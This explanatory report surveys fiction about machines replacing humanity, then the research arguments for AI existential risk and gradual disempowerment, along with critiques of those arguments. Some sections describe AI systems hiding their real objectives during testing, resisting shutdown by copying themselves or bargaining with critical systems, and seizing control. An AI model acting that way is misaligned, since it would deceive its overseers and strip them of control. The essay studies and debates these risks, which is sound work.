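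Even Asimov's own stories are not completely reassuring. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), researchers at a space station have to work near mild radiation, and robots keep dragging them away from it. The manufacturer therefore builds a few robots without the clause that forbids letting people come to harm, and keeps this secret from a public that already distrusts robots. One of these robots hides among dozens of identical-looking machines and nearly attacks the scientist who finds it.

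Asimov's laws of robotics protect people from injury, but they don't stop robots from displacing humanity. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), computers bound by the first law manage the world's economy. They conclude that they can best prevent harm by staying in charge, so they quietly move their opponents into harmless posts. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin accepts that humanity has lost its say in its own future and thinks this may be wonderful. In "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), a company asks two robots to work out which human beings most deserve obedience, and the robots conclude that they are themselves the most deserving human beings.

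Asimov wrote against the fear that machines would harm people, and he made his machines so protective that they ended up replacing people in charge. The computers Susan Calvin describes hurt hardly anyone, but nobody can remove them from their role.

### Machines that fight

Film-makers after him mostly went back to the story of revolt. In *The Terminator* (1984), an American defence system called Skynet becomes conscious and starts a nuclear war, and its machines hunt down the survivors. Goode attributes this to self-preservation, and the 1991 sequel explains that Skynet's operators had panicked and tried to switch it off.

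In *The Terminator* (1984), an artificial intelligence called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity and fails. By 2029 the human resistance has practically won, so the machines send an assassin back in time to kill Sarah Connor, a waitress whose son will lead the resistance. Most of the film shows her running from this one machine. Because humanity's survival depends on hers, the fear for a whole species becomes fear for one person.

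In *The Matrix* (1999), machines defeated humanity long ago but do not want to wipe it out. They grow people in pods, draw power from their bodies, and keep their minds occupied with a simulation of the late twentieth century. One of the machines' agents tells a prisoner that civilisation stopped being human when machines began to think for people. The film thus shows machines replacing humanity while the human species remains numerous. People would make a poor power source, because a body gives off less energy than its food contains, but the premise gives the machines a reason to keep them alive, which the plot requires.

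Baker (2024), in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, finds an "existential threat" in both films. The phrase fits both if it covers any permanent loss of humanity's future, but it doesn't distinguish a machine that tries to kill everyone from one that farms people.

*Ex Machina* (2014) is much smaller in scale. Nathan, a technology magnate, predicts that AIs will one day look back on humans the way humans look at fossils. Ava, the robot he has locked up, then kills him with another robot's help and walks out, leaving a young man trapped in the house. As in *Frankenstein*, the characters talk about the fate of the species, but the victims are individuals.

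### Machines that care, inherit or leave

Jack Williamson published "With Folded Hands" in 1947, in the same magazine that ran "Little Lost Robot" that year. Its humanoids conscientiously follow a single directive, to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They arrive in a small town and offer their services to Underhill, who sells less advanced household machines and soon loses his business. They forbid his wife to cook because kitchens contain knives, and they forbid scientific research because laboratories are dangerous. His daughter gives up the violin because she will never play as well as a humanoid.

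The humanoids treat unhappiness as an injury, and give drugs or brain surgery to people who stay unhappy. Their inventor, Sledge, built them after his discoveries led to a terrible war, and he made sure that no human could tamper with them. He tries to destroy the central brain that directs them but fails, and humanoid surgeons operate on him so that he no longer wants to. Underhill sees the result and hurriedly says that he is perfectly happy too.

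Nobody in the town dies, and the humanoids never rebel. In practice, they put guarding people from harm above almost any order people could give. In this report's terms, this is replacement without extinction, but much of the horror comes from people having nothing left to do. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began in 1987, people have handed the running of society to machines called Minds, but they may still climb mountains, take up dangerous sports, or leave. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* describes the novels as the most sustained fictional picture of a society governed by benevolent AI. Many readers would happily move there. Williamson's story is therefore a strong argument against keeping people from harm regardless of what they lose, but a weaker one against machines holding power.

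Peaceful succession is rarer on screen. Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* (2001) follows David, a robot boy built to love his adoptive mother. She abandons him, and he ends up trapped beneath the sea, which later freezes. Two thousand years later, slender machines dig him out of the ice. Humans have died out by then, but the film shows no war and gives no clear cause. The machines bear humans no grudge, study them with something like reverence, and bring David's mother back for a single day. This is terminal extinction, because the human species is gone, but not final extinction, because it has successors, who appear to have at least curiosity and kindness.

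The only threat comes in an earlier scene, when another robot, Joe, tells David that humans hate robots because they know that only robots will remain at the end. Joe's prediction comes true, but the audience is focused on whether a child will see his mother again. Many viewers took the slender machines for aliens and did not notice that artificial beings had inherited the Earth, perhaps because nobody had fought over it.

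In Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), a lonely man named Theodore falls in love with Samantha, an AI with a voice but no body. She grows faster than he does. Late in the film she admits that she is talking to 8,316 others at the same time and is in love with 641 of them. Soon afterwards, all the AIs leave together for somewhere people cannot follow. Goode sees in this an unsettling picture of humans as bystanders. They keep the planet, their jobs and their government, and lose only the belief that they were the most interesting minds around. Whether they have been replaced depends on what "leading" means, since they are no longer the most capable form of intelligent life but are again the only one in charge on Earth.

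### Where replacement fits among the common hopes and fears

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, by the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2019), is the broadest attempt to sort these stories. They surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and grouped what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear. Their claim covers the English-speaking West. Because the survey includes nonfiction, the pairs are a guide to recurring ideas about AI, not a count of how novels and films end.

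People hope AI will give them much longer lives ("immortality") but fear losing their identity in the process ("inhumanity"). They hope for a life free of work ("ease") but fear becoming redundant ("obsolescence"). They hope AI will satisfy their desires ("gratification") but fear that people will then no longer need one another ("alienation"). They also hope AI will give them power over others ("dominance") but fear that it will turn against them ("uprising").

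Cave and Dihal treat control as the factor that separates each hope from its corresponding fear. The hope of dominance through obedient weapons, for example, becomes the fear of an uprising when the weapons stop obeying their owner. The Royal Society also cites an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, in which control, or the loss of it, recurred in films about AI. Domin, too, assumes he can keep control. He believes that as long as he has Rossum's manuscript, a month without new robots will force the existing ones to submit.

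In *R.U.R.*, human births stop while the company still has the manuscript for making robots and nearly all its robots are obedient. People have lost control of their own future while still controlling their machines. The same is more or less true of anyone in Williamson's fiction who buys a humanoid because the neighbours have one. The fear of replacement is mainly about losing control over where humanity is going, rather than over the machines.

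None of the four pairs has a category for replacement of the species. "Uprising" covers Skynet and Radius, but it groups works by the machines' hostility, not by who is left afterwards. The Royal Society summarises this fear as AI "enslaving or destroying humans", which covers both *The Matrix* and *The Terminator* but not the gentle machines that succeed humanity in Spielberg's film. "Obsolescence" better fits the end of births, when Gall says that the world no longer needs people, but it usually means losing one's work.

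*Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, put the categories to the British public in terms further removed from human extinction. It described uprising as computers becoming "more powerful than us" and obsolescence as machines replacing "the need for humans in jobs, relationships and socialising". Neither description mentions extinction, so a person could agree with both and still expect the human species to last for ever.

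The other two pairs can also lead to replacement. People might improve their bodies until their descendants are no longer human, or they may stop having children if everyone prefers a companion like Samantha to a spouse. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Prove You’re Not a Robot* connects the first robots with an anxiety about "machinelike humans", and Jordan likewise thinks that Čapek's people and robots become essentially the same. Replacement is better understood as a possible extreme outcome of any of the four fears, which is probably why a scheme based on people's relations with machines does not list it separately.

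### What a plot needs

A story about the end of humanity needs someone to witness it and events that an audience can watch. The Royal Society points out that film and television need bodies, and that storytelling in general favours human actors in human dramas, so the easiest way to put a machine intelligence into a story is to make it look like a person. It can then have a person's motives, such as revenge, ambition or love.

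Fiction that casts the machine as a villain has to give it an intention. Many imagined disasters require none, including the paperclip maker and Critch and Tsimerman's farmland under solar panels, but a threat that works through land prices is difficult to film. A fight requires that the weaker side have a chance, so Skynet, which controls the world's missiles, must overlook a resistance and then fail to kill Sarah Connor, a waitress. The most awkward requirement is survivors, because complete extinction leaves nobody for the audience to worry about. Writers generally stop just short of it or continue with characters who are not human. Čapek keeps Alquist alive to speak for the dead, and Spielberg has to bring back a mother for a day.

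These habits probably make some futures easier to imagine than others. An audience familiar with *The Terminator* knows what a hostile machine looks like and expects people to get a second chance. It has seldom seen a population shrink because life became comfortable. Čapek could stage the siege with gunfire, but he could convey the missing births only through a newspaper and worried conversations.

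It is much less clear how far such plots shape what people fear. In Cave and colleagues' survey, 622 people described AI as they would to a friend, and only 14 mentioned fiction. Six of those named Spielberg's *A.I.* and two named *The Terminator*. The researchers considered these numbers too small to support a conclusion, and the title *A.I.* may itself have prompted some of the mentions. People may also absorb a plot without remembering where they got it. Goode defends vivid stories even when they mislead, arguing that a technical subject needs something to catch the public's attention before people will discuss it.

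Walton (2024), in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, looks mainly at short stories from the preceding decade and finds that writers still ask whether machines can feel, love or rebel, much as their predecessors did, and seldom write about how current AI works. Hugh Howey's story "Machine Learning" (2018), despite its title, is about robots on a building site who move towards a justified revolt. In Annalee Newitz's "The Blue Fairy's Manifesto" (2020), a robot organiser visits automated workplaces to recruit for a rebellion, with little success. Walton argues that presenting AI's harms as uprisings makes it hard to convey what those harms are like, because lost privacy or growing inequality does not resemble a human revolt.

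Walton's examples illustrate a conjecture and are not a representative sample. The complaint concerns harm to people living now, but it applies equally to slow replacement, which also involves no uprising. Writers can overcome the difficulty, as Williamson did in 1947 by describing a kitchen that a woman is not allowed to use and a violin that her daughter has stopped playing.

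## How do researchers argue that AI could end humanity?

The idea that machines might take over from people passed from literature into science partly through Samuel Butler. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, wrote *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He expected intellectuals to oppose thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs. He also argued that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so at some stage people "should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's *Erewhon*. Turing made this prediction in his own voice, whereas Butler had given it to an invented author and surrounded it with jokes. Turing did not explain why people would be unable to take control back.

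### From a radio talk to a theory of risk

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener rejected the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in. Checkers programs could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener worried mainly about speed. People might eventually understand anything a machine did, but perhaps only long after it had finished, much as a driver may react only after the car has hit the wall.

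Wiener also saw how an obedient machine could destroy its owners. He imagined one that learns to fight a push-button war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of the nation's survival. He therefore argued that people should make sure "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire. Researchers now call this the alignment problem.

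The statistician I. J. Good added the idea that machines might improve themselves. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits him with the basic argument. Good was hopeful, and his abstract begins with the claim that humanity's survival depends on building such a machine early. He added, in only half a sentence, that it would have to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

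Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, thought Good had avoided the most disturbing consequences. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if such an intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He thought humanity might go extinct, but that this was perhaps not the scariest possibility, because people might instead live on in something like the position of animals today.

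Vinge also argued that nobody could prevent it. If one country banned the research, another would gain the economic and military advantage. Locking the machine up would fail too, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its guards would have years of its own time to come up with "helpful advice" that would also set it free. Rules like Asimov's might work, but he thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would also make a machine less capable, so competition would favour machines without them.

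Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) could make humans an endangered species. According to CreativePro's *Notes from the Epicenter*, Joy's main concern was that all three technologies might produce things that copy themselves. Victor Frankenstein had the same concern when he imagined his creatures having children.

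Nick Bostrom developed these scattered warnings into a theory. In a 2002 paper, he defined existential risk to include the loss of humanity's potential as well as its extinction. In one of his examples, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem converts the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he argues that a similar catastrophe could be the default result of building such a machine, rather than a freak accident.

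### The takeover argument

Bostrom starts from the claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding ways to reach a goal, so a system could be excellent at planning and have no goal other than making paperclips.

Some writers disagree because they expect a superintelligence to adopt the values people would hold if they were impartial and ideally rational. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, answer that this assumes all sufficiently intelligent creatures would reach the same moral insights, which philosophers dispute. Even a system that recognised the right values might not act on them, just as people sometimes do what they know is wrong.

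If goals and intelligence are independent, a superintelligence could have dangerous goals, but it might just as well have good ones. Researchers argue that dangerous goals are likely because of how developers train AI systems. Developers mostly reward the behaviour they want, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes several small failures of this kind of training, although he doubts the larger argument. In one, the reward was badly chosen. Researchers rewarded a program for reducing the number of tomato plants it could see that needed water, and it put a bucket over its head. In another, the reward was sensible, but the program learned the wrong goal from it. It had learned to open chests with keys, but when researchers moved it to a place with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

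Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, think the kind of failure seen in the chest program is nearly unavoidable. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare training with evolution. Humans evolved a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, but later invented sweeteners that supply none. This would have been hard to predict from the "reward" alone.

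Researchers argue that a superintelligence whose only goal was to prove theorems would have reason to resist being switched off or altered and to acquire more computers, even if nobody had given it a survival instinct or a love of power. It would prove no theorems if someone switched it off, few if someone changed its goal to writing music, and more if it had more computers. The same reasoning works for most other goals, and researchers call this instrumental convergence. *Existential Indifference* (2026) lists four aims that Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro expected capable systems to share: continuing to exist, keeping their goals intact, improving their own thinking and acquiring resources.

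A system with such aims would also have a reason to behave well while people could still correct it. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes this as an adversarial relationship, in which the AI has an incentive to hide its real objective until humans can no longer interfere. This makes tests less reassuring, because a system may behave differently when it is being tested. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes adapt their behaviour.

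Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could prevent people from switching it off, which is often proposed as a safeguard. They say it could spread copies of itself through the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or break into critical systems and use them to bargain. They also quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests it might send its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments that have little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world. It wouldn't need a robot army. It wouldn't need to be conscious either, since a system can follow a strategy without experiencing anything.

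Rendall and colleagues compare humans trying to control such a system to small children trying to control an adult. Humans would probably fail if the gap in ability were that wide, but the argument for expecting such a gap rests largely on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion.

The last step in the argument is that losing control of a superintelligence could lead to human extinction. The physicist Stephen Hawking imagined someone in charge of a hydroelectric project that will flood an anthill. This person does not hate ants, but the ants drown. Humans need farmland, fresh water and a narrow range of temperatures, and a superintelligence might use the land and water for something else and let the temperature rise. Yudkowsky and Soares add that it might kill people deliberately, to stop them from building a rival superintelligence.

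The RAND scientist Michael Vermeer thought that an AI would have to work hard to kill the last scattered survivors. This objection has less force if people die as a side effect of what the AI does. An AI that covered the planet with power plants and computers would kill people on remote islands without having to find them. But it would have to build industry on a planetary scale while people were still around to object.

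Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. Rendall and colleagues are much less certain. They accept that nobody knows whether a superintelligence's goals would conflict with human ones, and write that none of their scenarios is "a foregone conclusion".

Rendall and colleagues mainly add an explanation of why governments might take the risk anyway. Building a powerful AI system without regard for safety is faster than building a safe one, so a government that believes it is in a race has a reason to neglect safety. They quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. Vinge had treated such competition as a permanent fact about humans, but Rendall and colleagues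 think people could still prevent it. In their view, China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, and American talk of a race could start one.

### Why the last deaths count for so much

Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone helps to explain why these researchers care whether there are survivors. With about 8 billion people alive, the smaller war would kill about 7.9 billion, and the larger war would kill only 80 million more. If only deaths count, the difference between peace and the smaller war is by far the bigger one. Parfit also counted the unborn, which makes the difference between the two wars bigger. On Carl Sagan's figure of 500 trillion future people, the larger war would prevent more than 60,000 times as many lives as there are people today.

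This calculation assumes that the survivors of the smaller war rebuild. If they never do, the smaller war may be nearly as bad as the larger one. Bostrom's definition covers this case by measuring lost potential, meaning everything that humanity and its descendants might still have become. He therefore doesn't count a war as an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovers, however many people die. A permanent tyranny can count as one even if it kills nobody.

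In a 2013 paper, Bostrom used the number of possible future lives to argue about priorities. He assumed 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth, which he considered a cautious figure. If a policy reduced the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or a probability of 10⁻⁸, the expected number of lives saved would be 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or a hundred million. Even a tiny reduction in the risk therefore seems to outweigh almost any ordinary good deed. Some readers take this as a reason to work on preventing extinction, while others suspect that the method is flawed, because nobody can measure a change in probability that small.

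Thorstad lists several reasons philosophers have given for denying that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe. Jan Narveson and Johann Frick doubt that creating people with good lives makes the world better. David Benatar's work suggests that humanity's descendants might suffer, and other philosophers suggest that its successors might be wiser than humans. These objections apply more to Parfit's calculation than to the fear of a takeover, because even someone who gives no weight to future generations has reason to protect the 8 billion people alive today.

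### Carlsmith's estimate

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the risk. He divided the argument into six claims about the years up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier claims were true.

| Claim | Probability, if the claims above it are true | Probability that all claims so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that plan and act well enough to be dangerous | 65% | 65% |
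| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over humans in ways that have a high impact | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until all of humanity has lost its power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

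Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5%. In 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The probabilities can be multiplied only because each one is conditional on the earlier claims being true. Thorstad restates the six claims without those conditions. Multiplying their probabilities would then require the claims to be independent, which they clearly are not.

The result is also very sensitive to modest changes. Raising every probability in the table by ten percentage points, with the last one capped at 100%, gives a total of about 13%, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.6%. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance that misaligned systems seek power is 55% or 75%, so the estimate is more useful for locating disagreements than for settling them. For example, Rendall and colleagues report that many experts now expect AI to match humans at most tasks within a decade.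 A reader who is therefore certain of the claim in the first row, and changes nothing else, gets about 8%. Most of the uncertainty is about alignment and whether people could contain systems that go wrong.

Carlsmith distinguished disempowerment from catastrophe. If people lost all their power, he gave about a one in twenty chance that the future would still go well, perhaps because the systems in charge turned out to have decent values. None of his six claims mentions killing, and his overall estimate of 5% includes futures in which humans survive but never regain control. It is therefore closer to an estimate of the probability of replacement, in its worst forms, than of extinction. The probability of extinction through this sequence must be lower, unless every catastrophic loss of power ends with everyone dead.

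His estimate also leaves out disasters in which humans use an obedient AI to kill one another, and he did not design it to cover gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence without any system seizing it.

### How this differs from the stories

Researchers' ideas about AI have more in common with screenwriters' than researchers sometimes admit. In the second *Terminator* film, Skynet attacks after its operators try to switch it off, which is a textbook case of instrumental convergence. But most rebellious machines in fiction also have a grievance. The robots in *R.U.R.* despise the people who use them, and much of the audience sympathises. The superintelligence in the takeover argument has no grievance, and it could harm even people who treated it kindly if they were in the way of its goals.

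Older tales about magic come closer to this indifference. Wiener mentions the sorcerer's apprentice, who gets a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it. Wiener also mentions W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives exactly that sum as compensation for his son's death in a factory. The magic in these tales does what the characters ask, without malice. Jack Williamson's humanoids are similar, guarding people from harm until life is barely worth living.

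The argument also differs from films such as The Terminator in that humans would have no chance to fight back. A superintelligence that planned well would do nothing alarming until it expected to succeed, and humanity would not get a second chance. Yudkowsky and Soares include an invented story in their book about an AI that escapes from its makers and eventually destroys humanity, but they present it as one example among countless possible ones. They think a real superintelligence would probably use methods that nobody today could describe. That is reasonable to believe about a much cleverer opponent, but it makes the prediction very hard to check.

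Carlsmith gives a probability for each step of his argument, so a reader who accepts his view of incentives but rejects his view of alignment can work out a new total. A film shows one future, which its audience can only believe or disbelieve. Carlsmith's 5% estimate also means that catastrophe probably won't happen by 2070. An uneventful twenty-first century would therefore not prove him wrong or show that precautions had been foolish.

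Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it.

### Would an AI seek that much power?

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but argues that very little follows from this. Money would help him reach many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Some people do rob banks, but hardly anyone seeks permanent control over all of humanity, and most people find the idea unappealing. The takeover argument requires that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek such control, and Thorstad thinks its defenders have mostly shown only that power would be useful to these agents.

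He similarly argues that an AI can be misaligned without being dangerous, for example if it cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea. To threaten humanity, a system would have to place far too little weight on avoiding humanity's disempowerment, or value something else so highly that it outweighed everything. The failures with tomatoes and keys come from very simple programs and are far less severe.

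Some researchers have tried to close this gap with mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorem in 2021. They define power as an agent's ability to reach valuable states in the future, and try to show that, in a certain sense, "most" possible reward functions favour keeping options open. A switched-off agent has hardly any options, so the theorem seems to imply that most agents would avoid being switched off. Thorstad replies that this does not establish that they would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. An agent might keep its options open in more limited ways, as a person does by refusing to sign a long lease.

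Thorstad also tested an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagined a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives everyone on Earth tumours to run more medical trials. Thorstad described the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he called far from the best available. It rejected the plan and gave sound moral reasons. He concludes that systems trained on huge amounts of human writing are much less likely than simple programs to misread an instruction so badly.

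This is good evidence that language models understand what people mean, but weaker evidence about what they will do. Rendall and colleagues point out that trainers reward a system for what it does and largely do not know why it does it. They also cite reports from 2026 of AI systems that knowingly broke rules to earn reward. Such rule-breaking is still much less extreme than seeking power on the scale Thorstad has in mind.

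*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against picturing an AI as a machine with one overriding goal. It argues that humans have many inconsistent goals, which helps them adapt to circumstances that no amount of intelligence could have predicted. A truly intelligent AI would need the same flexibility, and language models learn from texts that express a great variety of human values. If so, the paperclip machine is a poor guide to real systems. But an agent with many goals can still do harm. The engineers who flood the anthill in Hawking's example presumably have many goals too, and the ants would be safe only if protecting them were one of those goals and carried enough weight.

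### Can anyone reason about something so speculative?

The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can constructively define a superintelligence if we assume that people cannot currently conceive of one. Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Before modern medicine, people could hardly have conceived of viruses, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger.

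The reply is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the risk because it is strange. It does not show that the risk is high, since people have also failed to conceive of many things that never existed. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

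These researchers argue that the possible harm justifies precautions even for people who think the fear is probably unfounded. Russell compares doing nothing with driving towards a cliff and hoping the car runs out of petrol first. The argument is sensible if the catastrophe has a reasonable chance of happening. Without that condition, it would justify precautions against any imagined disaster that was terrible enough, so advocates of precaution still need an estimate of the probability, however rough, like Carlsmith's.

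### Would society have time to respond?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will determine how fast this happens. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They call the belief that a superintelligence would simply overcome such obstacles "technological determinism", and they find it among both the heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics. Kapoor and Narayanan had already objected to the habit of treating AI as "akin to a separate species" in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

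Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that an intelligence explosion is close. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can easily check and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If AI cannot yet do original research on AI, the explosion Good described cannot start. They still take the possibility seriously enough to plan regular tests for it.

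If they are right, AI systems would fail visibly for years, and people could learn from the failures. Defenders of the takeover argument can reply, drawing on Wiener's point about speed, that regulators, courts and companies take months or years to react, and a machine that acts in seconds may finish before they begin. Defenders can also reply that people respond to problems they notice, and a misaligned system would have reason to hide its failures from them.

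How well these replies work depends on the obstacle. Clinical trials take years partly because of legal requirements, which a system that had escaped human control would ignore. Factories take time to build because concrete has to set and machines have to be delivered, and greater intelligence could not entirely remove those delays. A takeover that needed only persuasion and computer code could therefore happen much faster than one that needed new industry. The scenario in which people die because machines use up their land would need a great deal of industry.

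Kapoor and colleagues want a broad range of defences, so that safety does not depend on anyone spotting the danger in time. Alignment is one of these defences, and they consider resilience the most neglected. A hospital with its own generator and paper records can cope better with an attack on the power grid, whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign army or an AI system. A generator may well help against the weaker AI systems that come first, though Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that it is no help against a superintelligence. Much of the disagreement is over whether people will get any practice at defending against the weaker systems.

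The philosopher Petr Jedlička takes the sociological objection further in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He complains that writers on AI risk imagine societies that slide towards disaster without reflecting, organising or fighting back. His main targets are scenarios of slow decline, in which people would have decades to react. The criticism has less force against a takeover that lasts a week, but even a sudden takeover would come after years of public argument. Jedlička thinks the expectation of superintelligence alone could cause major social conflict before the machine exists, and that the conflict could redirect the technology or stop it. Carlsmith's 80% figure for incentives is partly a guess about how that conflict would turn out.

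## Could humanity be displaced without being attacked?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI system trying to take it from them. This requires only that AI keeps getting better at useful work and that companies, governments and ordinary people have good reasons to use it, whereas a sudden takeover requires a misaligned superintelligence that plans against its makers. Samuel Butler imagined people living comfortably as the caretakers of machines, because the machines would need them. The paper asks what would happen to people if they were no longer needed.

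### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "aligned" to societies as well as AI systems, and call an economy or government aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. They consider today's institutions fairly well aligned, though far from perfect. This is partly because people deliberately keep them that way by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that institutions can't run without human work and thought. People hardly notice this dependence because it has always existed.

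Someone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she can afford it because someone pays for her work. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at about 60% of the economy's output for over a century. If AI systems do her job more cheaply, she loses her wages and, with them, her small influence over what the economy produces. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for that work as well. In their simple model, wages rise at first, which might last for years, and then collapse before automation is complete.

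Culture has also depended on people, because ideas, songs and religions spread only if someone passes them on. An ideology that ruined everyone who held it would eventually run out of believers, which put a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become. AI systems can now write and recommend things themselves, so a harmful idea might keep spreading after it had ruined the people who believed it.

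Kulveit and colleagues offer an early and mostly harmless example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later AI systems. Even systems from other companies can slip into the character after a few lines of prompting. But it was mostly people who spread the character, because they found Sydney fascinating. The example shows that AI can preserve a piece of culture, but it is much weaker evidence that culture could continue without people.

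Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need helped make states more responsive to them. A government that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator depends on police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated police would be less likely to refuse, and automated surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it grew.

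### An invented country that stops living on wages

In this invented example, a country taxes all income at 30%. Its government is considering a school programme that would cost $10 billion a year and raise everyone's wages by a tenth.

| Stage | Wages ($bn) | Income from machine output ($bn) | Total tax revenue ($bn) | Share of revenue from wages | Extra tax the schools would bring in ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
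| Early | 600 | 100 | 210 | 86% | 18 |
| Middle | 300 | 1,200 | 450 | 20% | 9 |
| Late | 60 | 3,000 | 918 | 2% | 1.8 |

At the early stage, even a government that cared only about money would build the schools, because they would bring in $8 billion more than they cost. By the late stage, the schools would lose $8.2 billion a year. A month-long strike by every worker would cost the early government about 7% of its annual revenue, even if all the machines kept running. It would cost the late government less than 0.2%.

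The later government is also more than four times as rich, so it could pay for the schools much more easily, but it has lost a motive to do so. Whether the children get their schools depends on whether voters can still insist on them or the people in charge happen to care.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government with "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, uses the same comparison to argue that governments should pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after people. Its claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong about Saudis and Omanis, although they have little say in how they are governed. Norway has also earned a lot from oil and is still a democracy, probably in part because it was one before it found the oil.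 A country's institutions at the time its revenue shifts may therefore matter as much as the shift.

In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but have little influence. They might live on dividends or a basic income and be richer than ever, while AI systems made most of the economy's decisions. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who produce more elaborate art and reach more people than before but have little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because businesses run by AI outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Food may become unaffordable while entertainment costs almost nothing.

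### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another can move the problem to the institution doing the correcting. If the state taxed AI companies and shared out the money, citizens who once funded the government would depend on its payments, so it would gain power over them just as it stopped needing them. Similarly, a government that protected people from manipulative AI content would need the power to decide what they may read and watch.

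Companies would have the money and the motive to influence politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. But many governments eventually restricted smoking, which supports a more hopeful view. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those governments still depended on the people who wanted the restrictions.

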